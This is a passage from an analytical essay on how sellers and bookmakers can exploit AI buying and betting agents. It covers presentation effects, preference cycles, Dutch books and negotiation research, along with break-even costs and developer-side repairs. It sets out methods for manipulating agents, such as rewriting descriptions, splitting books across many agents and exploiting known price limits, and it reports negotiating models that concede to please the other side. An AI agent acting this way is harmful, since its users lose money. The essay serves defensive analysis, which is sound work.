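A seller can raise its sales without changing its price or finding a cycle in the agent's preferences, by learning how the agent responds to presentation. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* tested this in a mock online shop. An agent received a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four, was asked to pick a good one for a typical person, and put one in its cart. The agents were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the eight product categories ranged from toothpaste to washing machines.

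For each category and buyer, the researchers ran 200 trials with the products in shuffled positions and recorded how often the agent bought each one. They then chose one product at random from those with any sales. A second model, acting for the product's seller, received the screenshot, the product's features and every competitor's market share, and rewrote the description to appeal to the buyer. The researchers told it not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. They then repeated the 200 trials with the same shuffles, changing only the description.

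The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. These gains are substantial, since an even split among eight products would give each 12.5%. But the change was statistically significant in only six of the 24 combinations of category and buyer. Those six gains ranged from 9 to 23.6 points, and the largest was for an iPhone cover sold to Gemini. One or two of the 24 tests would probably appear significant by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain gains this large.

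A seller that gains 5.6 percentage points of 1,000 monthly purchases, at a margin of $10 a sale, earns about $560 more a month. It needs to know only the agents' typical behaviour, not any one user's limit, and it keeps earning for as long as the description works. The seller in the experiment had only one attempt at rewriting its description, whereas a seller with a copy of the agent could test dozens of versions. However, only one seller in each category rewrote its description, and the researchers acknowledge that the gains might shrink if all of them did.

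The shop itself has stronger levers than the sellers do. The researchers randomly varied positions, labels, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and then fitted a model that scores each product. For Claude, a product's score falls by 1.623 whenever the natural logarithm of its price rises by 1, and increases by 1.060 if the shop labels it "Overall Pick". The label therefore makes up for multiplying the price by

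exp(1.060 / 1.623) = 1.92,

which is an increase of 92%. The table gives the price increase that each advantage offsets.

| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" label | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | About 100% | About 100% | 17% |
| Average rating higher by 0.1 | About a third | 67% | About a quarter |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

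Some of these responses are sensible, since a higher rating is evidence of quality and a shop's recommendation may be too. Being in the top row is very little evidence of quality, because the researchers assigned positions at random. An agent that would pay double for a product because of its row is inconsistent, and the seller exploits this by selling it one product at a high price, not by leading it through a cycle of trades.

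Agents also overlooked obvious advantages. When one of several otherwise identical products was 1% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to pick it in more than 63% of cases. A seller facing that model would gain little from slightly undercutting its rivals. Newer models made fewer of these mistakes.

A seller's knowledge of these responses can go out of date. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top row, and market shares shifted considerably among products.

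### Coherent but mistaken probabilities

The agent in the desert, which was coherent but wrong about rain, could lose money on average without facing a Dutch book. Catonini and Lanzani study this kind of loss in agents that update their probabilities correctly but misunderstand how the evidence arises. They prove that such an agent can't suffer a guaranteed loss unless it treats as possible something the evidence has ruled out. But a bookmaker can offer it bets that lose on average whatever the truth is.

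One of their examples is a variation on the Monty Hall game, simplified here with invented prices. A prize is behind one of three doors. The agent gets a random door, and a host who knows where the prize is opens one of the other two, always an empty one. The agent thinks the two closed doors are now equally likely to hide the prize. Its probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 are coherent, and it willingly pays 0.45 for a bet that pays 1 if the prize is behind its own door.

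The host can always find an empty door to open, so opening one doesn't change the 1/3 chance that the agent's door hides the prize. The agent loses 0.45 − 0.33, or about 0.12, on average. This average is the same wherever the prize is, because the agent's door is random.

Any one agent may win, but if 1,000 agents with the same misconception play separately, they pay 450 in total and collect about 333, give or take 15. The bookmaker is then almost certain to profit, by about 117. Catonini and Lanzani make the same point about large populations, and it applies directly to the many agents that run on one widely used model.

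The bookmaker has to understand the game better than the agent does, but not perfectly. Catonini and Lanzani show that a bookmaker whose understanding is somewhat wrong can still construct such bets, as long as the agent's beliefs differ enough from its own.

### Do negotiators use what they know?

So far, the seller has posted a price and the agent has accepted or refused it. If they haggle instead and a language model bargains for the seller, the seller's knowledge of the agent helps only if the model uses it.

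Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had language models negotiate the sale of a car. The two sides had to agree on ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty, and each side had private weights for them. In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities, with instructions to use it as leverage and concede no more than necessary. The researchers ran 100 negotiations under each condition with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and scored each side's result from 0, its walk-away point, to 1, its ideal deal.

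| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer and hurt the seller. The buyer gained almost nothing from knowing the seller's priorities. In a repeat of the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, informing the seller again raised the buyer's score by 0.07 and slightly lowered the seller's.

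The models' written reasoning described the other side's priorities accurately, often before any offer. But the sellers tended to use this knowledge to please the buyer, giving up terms the buyer cared about without asking for anything back. Requiring both sides to write down what they would concede and what they would demand in return before every offer didn't make the deals more efficient. Among informed Qwen negotiators, it raised the share of negotiations that ended without a deal from 13% to 20%.

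The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. A seller with a map would therefore do better to use it to work out an opening price in advance than to give it to a model and rely on the model to bargain well.

A ranked list is also less useful to a seller than the buyer's reservation price, say $300, because knowing that the buyer cares most about price doesn't tell the seller what to charge. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the more useful kind of knowledge. Its TERMS-Bench benchmark has a model negotiate a single price with a simulated opponent. The opponent is a program with fixed rules and three hidden traits: its reservation price, its urgency, and whether it is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. Because the researchers know the rules, they can compute a reference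 policy that bargains as well as possible while inferring the traits.

Without being told the traits, 13 models captured between 19% and 69% of the available surplus. Most reached a deal nearly every time one was possible, so the differences came from the prices they negotiated. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of the possible deals but got only 52% of the surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3% and got 69%.

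The researchers then tested how much of each model's shortfall against the reference policy came from ignorance. They first gave the model the exact probabilities a perfect reasoner would assign to the hidden traits, and later told it the traits themselves.

- For Claude Opus 4.7, the probabilities closed 1% of the gap. Revealing the traits closed another 130%, so the informed model did better than the reference policy.
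- For Grok 4.20, the figures were 18% and 82%, which together closed the whole gap.
- For Claude Opus 4.6, they were 18% and 53%, and the remaining 29% came from failing to make the best use of what it knew.
- For GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, 98% of the gap remained after it knew everything.

Only strong models, then, can profit from knowing a reservation price. In a less favourable summary of some further tests, Zhang and colleagues report that even leading models closed only a limited fraction of the gap when they could see the hidden information. Both results concern a simulated opponent whose rules never change.

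All 13 models in the benchmark captured less surplus when the opponent's messages gave honest hints about its attitude than when the messages were noncommittal. Zhang and colleagues think that warm messages led the models to concede too much and that messages applying pressure disrupted their bargaining.

A trial with real customers produced a similar failure. In 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, in effect announcing a reservation price, but Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. Customers also talked it into discounts, and the shop lost money. This is one anecdote about a model that is now well over a year old, but it shows that a seller can know a buyer's valuation and fail to use it.

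### Bargaining well without knowing the other side's limit

Skill can partly replace knowledge. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, to haggle over products from Amazon. If the buyer's budget is B, the seller's cost is C and they agree on a price P, the buyer's reward is

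(B − P) / |B − C|.

The buyer never learns C. It gets 1 if it pays only the seller's cost, 0 if it pays its whole budget or walks away, and −1 if it offers more than its budget.

Early in its 60 rounds of training, the buyer learned to open with very low offers, which for a while were so low that sellers refused to deal. It then raised its opening offers, and sellers began to make deals again. Finally, it lowered its opening offers again but kept the sellers negotiating, and still closed about 90% of the possible deals.

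On products it hadn't seen, the trained buyer captured 84% of the available surplus in the deals it closed, compared with 44% for GPT-5.4. Both closed about 92% of possible deals. On one product with a list price of $70 and a budget of $56, the untrained version opened at $50 and agreed to pay the full $56 as soon as the seller asked for $60. The trained one opened at $10 and paid $30.

The buyer trained against a copy of the model it started from. Someone who can run the other side's model can also practise against it thousands of times, without recording its prices. The skill partly carried over to a seller the buyer had never faced. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer's average reward was 0.41, compared with 0.18 when GPT-5.4 was the buyer.

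Two other results are more encouraging for a seller hoping to take the surplus. Liu and colleagues found that untrained models acting as buyers often reveal their price limits outright or open close to them, as did the one that offered $50 from a budget of $56. A seller might therefore learn a careless agent's limit in one conversation with the live agent, without a copy. A seller who knows the limit needs very little skill if it won't move from a price just below it. Liu and colleagues also tested a stubborn seller, told to praise its own position and refuse almost every offer. GPT-5.4 kept less than 2% of the surplus in the deals it closed with this seller, which means it paid nearly its whole budget, and even the trained buyer kept only 13%.

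### Valuations or incoherence?

| Source of profit | Must the agent be incoherent? | What the bookmaker must know | Most it can earn | Agent's user, compared with no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known reservation price | No | The agent's limit for one good | The surplus in each sale | No worse off |
| Preference cycle or Dutch book | Yes | Several limits or prices that conflict | No fixed ceiling while the agent keeps trading | Certain to lose |
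| Response to presentation | No | Which descriptions and positions win sales | The margin on the extra sales | Often better off, but less than with the best choice |
| Mistaken probabilities | No | The agent's prices, and something better about the event | The stake times the error in the probability, on average | Loses on average |

Known valuations are arguably a more important source of profit than inconsistent preferences. Every agent that buys things has reservation prices, even if its preferences are perfectly coherent. Wang and colleagues found fewer preference cycles in more capable models, so cycles may become rarer while reservation prices remain. Selling at a reservation price also takes only one trade. If the agent refuses to pay $299 for a ticket, the seller still has the ticket and can offer it to someone else. Exploiting a cycle takes several trades, and if the agent stops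 partway through, the bookmaker may be left without its most valuable good.

The argument for exploiting incoherence is that only a preference cycle or a Dutch book can take everything the agent has. A seller can't extract more than the agent thinks its purchases are worth, and must own something the agent wants. A bookmaker who finds a cycle can start with any three goods in it and drain the account. In practice, though, this loss is limited too. At $15 a round, an agent with $1,000 can pay for only 66 rounds, and it could notice the pattern during any of them.

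Whether an agent loses more through its known valuations or its inconsistent preferences depends on how often it trades. In the ticket example, knowing the limit earned the seller $59 more than charging $240 would have. A loop worth $15 would have to run four times on each customer to match that. A shopping agent that buys one ticket a month gives the bookmaker few chances to repeat a loop, so its valuations are the greater weakness. An agent that bets or trades all day with a large balance buys and sells the same things repeatedly, so a small inconsistency can cost it more over a week than one bad price.

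The two weaknesses can also combine, and the user of a shopping agent can then lose money even on a single purchase. The argument that a buyer charged $299 is no worse off assumes that the ticket really is worth $300 to the user, but an agent's limit can depend on how the product is described. When Buecheler and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between two pairs of headphones, the sentence about audio experts was worth an extra 19.8% to it. If the same premium applied to a choice between buying and not buying, an agent that would pay at most $100 for a pair without that sentence would pay nearly $120 with it. A seller who knew this could charge $119, and if the recommendation meant nothing, the user would have paid $19 more than the headphones were worth.

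## What limits the profit once the inconsistencies are known

Even with a complete preference map and a live agent that will honour every price on it, a bookmaker must still recover the cost of the map, pay fees, and find agents with enough money and permission to make the trades.

### The break-even stake

Let T be the total stake, a the arbitrage profit per unit staked, f the fees per unit staked, Q the cost of the queries, and L the losses on trades that fail partway through. The bookmaker's profit is

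(a − f)T − Q − L,

which is zero when

T = (Q + L) / (a − f).

The table assumes no failed trades and $800 of queries, about what Wang and colleagues spent questioning 20 models. Its arbitrage profits are the lowest and highest averages that Andrews and Sarkar found among their 15 models.

| | GPT-OSS-120B | Mistral Small 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage profit per unit staked | 0.002067 | 0.1994 |
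| Break-even stake, no fees | $387,000 | $4,000 |
| Break-even stake, fees of 0.1% of the stake | $750,000 | $4,030 |
| Break-even stake, fees of 0.5% of the stake | None, since fees exceed the profit | $4,100 |

Andrews and Sarkar computed these profits from stated probabilities and never traded on them.

The total stake is the money both sides together must set aside until the bets settle. The buyer of a bet puts up its price, and the seller puts up the rest of the payout. In the earlier share example, if neither side may offset one bet against another, the agent puts up about 68 cents of each dollar staked and the bookmaker 32 cents. With the same split, a stake of $387,000 would need about $262,000 from agents. They wouldn't need it all at once, because bets on the next day's return settle in a day. Staking $10,000 a day for 39 days comes to about the same total.

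The verdict on GPT-OSS-120B is slightly too harsh, because a bookmaker with a map of its inconsistencies can see which bets are worth making. The arbitrage profit was at least 0.01 on six of the 100 stock-days. A bookmaker who traded only on days like those would keep at least 0.005 after fees of 0.5%, and would need to stake at most $160,000 to break even. Finding those days requires querying the model about all the others too, but 14 answers about a share cost well under a dollar.

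Fixed charges take a larger share of the profit when each agent can stake only a little. With $100 staked on each book, the bookmaker makes 21 cents on each one from GPT-OSS-120B. If a book takes three trades at 5 cents each, less than 6 cents is left, and the bookmaker needs about 14,100 books instead of 3,900 to recover the $800.

Failed trades also matter more when the margin is thin. Suppose one book in ten fails and the bookmaker has to get rid of the leftover bets at a loss. With GPT-OSS-120B, losing 1.9 cents per dollar staked on the failed books cancels the profit on the other nine. With Mistral Small 3.2, the bookmaker would still come out ahead after losing every dollar staked on the failed books. But Mistral's forecasts are among the less accurate, so someone who wants an agent to bet for them has good reason to choose another model.

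At $15 a round, a bookmaker needs 54 rounds of a loop of swaps to recover $800. But the fees depend on the price of the goods and can exceed what the agent pays. If the goods cost $300 each and a shop handles every swap as a refund and a new sale, a 2% payment fee on the new sale is $6, which is more than the $5 the agent pays for the swap.

### Permission to trade

An agent that is only allowed to buy is safe from any Dutch book that requires it to sell. In the share example, it could make only one of the three trades, buying the bet on either small move.

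If the agent only buys bets, the bookmaker can find the remaining guaranteed profit by requiring every stake in the linear program to be negative or zero. The profit then depends only on prices that are too high. In the share example, raising the price of the bet on a small rise from 0.3833 to 0.4167 makes the three prices coherent without lowering any of them, so the guaranteed profit is zero. The agent in the rain example, whose two prices add up to 1.10, loses as much as before.

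Spending caps limit the stake. The agent's software or the user's bank can enforce a cap outside the language model, so no wording of an offer can get round it. If each agent can stake $100 a month, the bookmaker makes 21 cents a month from an agent with GPT-OSS-120B's prices and $20 from one with Mistral's. Recovering $800 in a month would take about 3,900 agents of the first kind or 40 of the second.

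Some users will also insist on approving each purchase. A single swap may look reasonable to them, but someone asked to confirm three headphone swaps in ten minutes will probably get suspicious. Users who don't check are better targets, although they have a reason to give the agent a low spending cap. Agents that trade all day with large balances would be better still, but the firms that run them are the most likely to watch for losses.

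### Noticing the loop

Gustafsson's pump works even on an agent with foresight, but limiting the losses takes only hindsight, which the text of the current session supplies.

The obvious defense, refusing any trade that would return the agent to goods it held earlier with less money, can increase the bookmaker's profit. In the earlier headphones example, the agent pays 0.50 to swap A for C and 0.40 to swap C for B, then accepts 0.25 to swap B back for A. Under the rule, the agent refuses the last swap and keeps B, so it has paid 0.90 to replace A with B, though it would have paid only 0.20 if offered that swap directly. If A and B cost the bookmaker the same, the rule raises the bookmaker's profit from 0.65 to 0.90.

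A better rule is to compare each offer with every position the agent has held. When the bookmaker offers B for C and 0.40, the agent checks whether it would give up its original A and 0.90 for B. It wouldn't, so it refuses and keeps C, for which it has paid exactly its limit. An agent that follows this rule never ends up with something it likes less than what it started with. The rule requires one extra comparison for each earlier position and a record that carries over between sessions.

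### Rivals and the law

Rival bookmakers with the same map compete the profit away if the agent compares their offers. If it doesn't, they still use up its spending cap, perhaps after one bookmaker has made its first trade but before it can make its second. If 1,000 agents can each lose $20 a month and each bookmaker has monthly costs of $800, the $20,000 total covers the costs of 25 bookmakers. A 26th would push average revenue below cost. More bookmakers also cause more complaints, so the developer is likely to find the fault sooner.

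The legal risk is hard to estimate. Norway's Supreme Court narrowly acquitted the Timber Hill traders, who had given no false information and had taken money from a professional firm. A bookmaker who drains a private person's shopping account, perhaps by inventing a recommendation from audio experts, is in a weaker position. The queries could also be used as evidence against the bookmaker, because the company that sold them may have a record of the bookmaker's search for ways to make the agent lose.

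Even a 1% chance of $50,000 in legal costs adds $500 to the expected cost, which raises the break-even stake by about $242,000 for GPT-OSS-120B and $2,500 for Mistral Small 3.2.

A user may be able to undo the profit without a lawyer, because many card payments can be disputed afterwards. A Dutch book guarantees a profit only if both sides settle every bet. Suppose the agent in the rain example has bought both bets and it rains. If the user recovers the 0.50 paid for the bet on no rain, the bookmaker has collected 0.60 and paid out 1, a loss of 0.40.

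### Repairs without retraining

Before releasing an agent, its developer can run the same search as the bookmaker. The developer's copy is also more accurate, because it has the real system prompt and tools.

Even if Goldstein is right that language models are bound to be incoherent, the developer only needs the agent's trades to be coherent, and ordinary software can ensure that.

The simplest way to limit the profit is a price list. The model values each good once, and the software stores the prices and accepts or refuses later offers by comparing them with the list. A price list can't contain a preference cycle, so a seller can't lead the agent through one by rewording offers. But a good's value to the user changes. A second pair of headphones is worth less than the first, for example, so the developer has to update the list without letting a seller's wording influence the new prices.

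*LLM-RankFusion* describes a related method for ranking search results, which combines the output of several rankers to remove cycles, and reports significantly fewer inconsistent comparisons. In 2025, Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper pointed out that Dutch books and money pumps could exploit language models. Andrews mentions that they proposed correcting the models' answers after they are given.

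The developer can make the agent's probabilities more coherent by asking about related events in one query, which nearly eliminated GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. But the software has to identify which events are related, and the bookmaker chooses the bets. If the software groups events by share, the bookmaker can offer bets that link two shares.

The software can also move the model's probabilities to the nearest coherent ones. Dragonevskiy tried this on 206 pairs of statements with the smallest Qwen2.5 model in his experiments (1.5 billion parameters). The correction removes every Dutch book within a pair, but its effect on accuracy was mixed. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% for pairs made of a claim and its negation. It fell from 50.0% to 46.8% for pairs that stated the same claim in two ways, since making two answers agree doesn't help if the model was guessing both times.

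### Repairs by retraining

Dragonevskiy also retrained the model in two versions. One learned only to answer factual questions. The other learned from the same questions but was also penalised for the profit a bookmaker could make from its answers and for the squared error of its probabilities on claims with known answers. He trained each version ten times and tested it on new material.

| | Facts only | With the two penalties |
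|---|---|---|
| Profit from a claim and its negation (median) | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Profit from one claim in Russian and English formats (mean) | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 94.0% | 91.4% |

The penalty for squared error was essential. Without it, half the runs in an earlier experiment became coherent by sacrificing accuracy, for example assigning 0.5 to everything. The penalty alone did not narrow the gap between the two formats, so the improvement there came from training against the bookmaker.

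On paper, the repaired model is still worth exploiting. At a profit of 0.041 per unit staked, it would take about $19,500 of bets to recover $800 spent on queries, compared with $6,900 for the version trained only on facts. The method was less reliable on a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, where one run in four fell to 51% accuracy on facts. Four more runs with adjusted settings avoided this drop, but that is too few to be sure the new settings prevent it.

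The version trained only on facts became less coherent on a kind of question it hadn't practised, such as whether the heights of three mountains fit together. Its incoherence rose from 0.0036 before training to 0.020 after. A developer who fine-tunes a model to shop may therefore introduce inconsistencies that the original didn't have. Instructions can also make a model less consistent. Andrews cites a finding by Wen that giving a model a persona such as "economist" substantially reduces its compliance with GARP, the consistency rule for purchases.

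Other methods of improving a model's probabilities don't necessarily reduce its inconsistencies. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that common ways of matching a model's confidence to its accuracy left its logical violations unchanged. A related workshop paper, *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, describes training that directly penalises four kinds of Dutch book. This training produced more coherent probabilities than training on squared error, including on questions unlike those the model was trained on.

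There is less evidence about repairing preferences. *Aligning with Logic* (2024) describes a method that turns noisy pairwise comparisons into a consistent ranking, adds the comparisons that follow logically from it, and trains a model on the result. The trained models' choices became more consistent without moving away from human preferences.

Andrews proposes a more general method in *Revealed Rationality*. A developer would give the model invented budgets and prices, compute Afriat's index from its purchases, and penalise it for any shortfall from 1. Nobody has to label the right purchases, because the index depends only on whether the purchases are consistent with each other. A second model could invent problems that target the first one's weaknesses, and the developer could word each problem in several ways so that inconsistencies between wordings also count. No training experiment backs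 the proposal.

Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, are wary of using the index this way because of evidence that it is sensitive to the test's design. They instead fine-tuned Chronos-2, Amazon's forecasting model, on the records of 50,000 artificial shoppers. Their program drew baskets at random and tried to keep only those that left each shopper's record consistent with GARP. After fine-tuning, the model's error in predicting the choices of 154 real people fell by 31% for the next choice and by 17 to 18% over longer periods, though only 20 of the 154 were fully consistent.

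Chronos-2 predicts other people's purchases and makes none of its own, so this experiment doesn't show that an agent trained the same way would stop choosing in cycles. It may be more useful to sellers, who want to predict what real buyers will do.

### One fault shared by many agents

A bookmaker can spread the cost of one search over every agent that has the same fault. The interrupted loop in an earlier example earned only $0.64 on average, but running it once on each of 1,250 agents would cover $800 of queries.

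With many agents, the bookmaker can also give each one a single trade. In the share example, one agent could buy the bet on either small move while two others sell the bets on a small fall and a small rise. The bookmaker makes the same profit, but each agent may win or lose, and only the three together are certain to lose.

The same trick works with goods. Suppose three agents all prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and each holds a different good. The bookmaker gives C to the agent with A, B to the agent with C, and A to the agent with B, and collects a fee from each. Each agent now holds something it prefers, and none has traded through the whole cycle. But their users together own the same three goods as before and have paid three fees. One agent's trades would not reveal the pattern, so only someone who can see many customers' trades, such as the developer, could notice it.

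When agents share a fault, a wrong price on the map may be wrong for all of them, so 1,000 incomplete books can all fail on the same bet. It makes sense for the bookmaker to try a few small trades before dealing with every agent.

How long the fault lasts depends partly on who controls the model. A company that rents out access can retrain the model and remove the fault from every agent that moves to the new version. Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, so each developer using one has to repair or replace it.

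### Who has the advantage?

A developer who wants a flawless model has to remove every profitable loop, and proving that none is left takes far more queries than finding the one loop a bookmaker needs.

Better search tools can help both bookmakers and the people training a model. Dragonevskiy trained a small program to divide a budget among eight possible sets of bets, four of them real Dutch books and four that only looked like Dutch books. Its inputs were the prices and simple features of the wording, but not which sets were real. The share of its budget that went to the real ones rose from about half to 75%. He used the program to train a model, but a bookmaker could also use one to pick targets.

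The developer has much less to do if the software checks trades instead of certifying the model. An agent that makes 20 trades a month has only those 20 to check against its past positions and open bets, however many cycles its model contains. The bookmaker then has to split each loop among several agents, which requires customers with the right goods, permissions and spare budget at the same time. For now, the bookmaker probably has the advantage against an agent that trades on its model's raw answers, but the developer probably has it when software checks every trade. These checks don't stop a seller from charging just under an agent's reservation price, because that sale is consistent with the agent's preferences.
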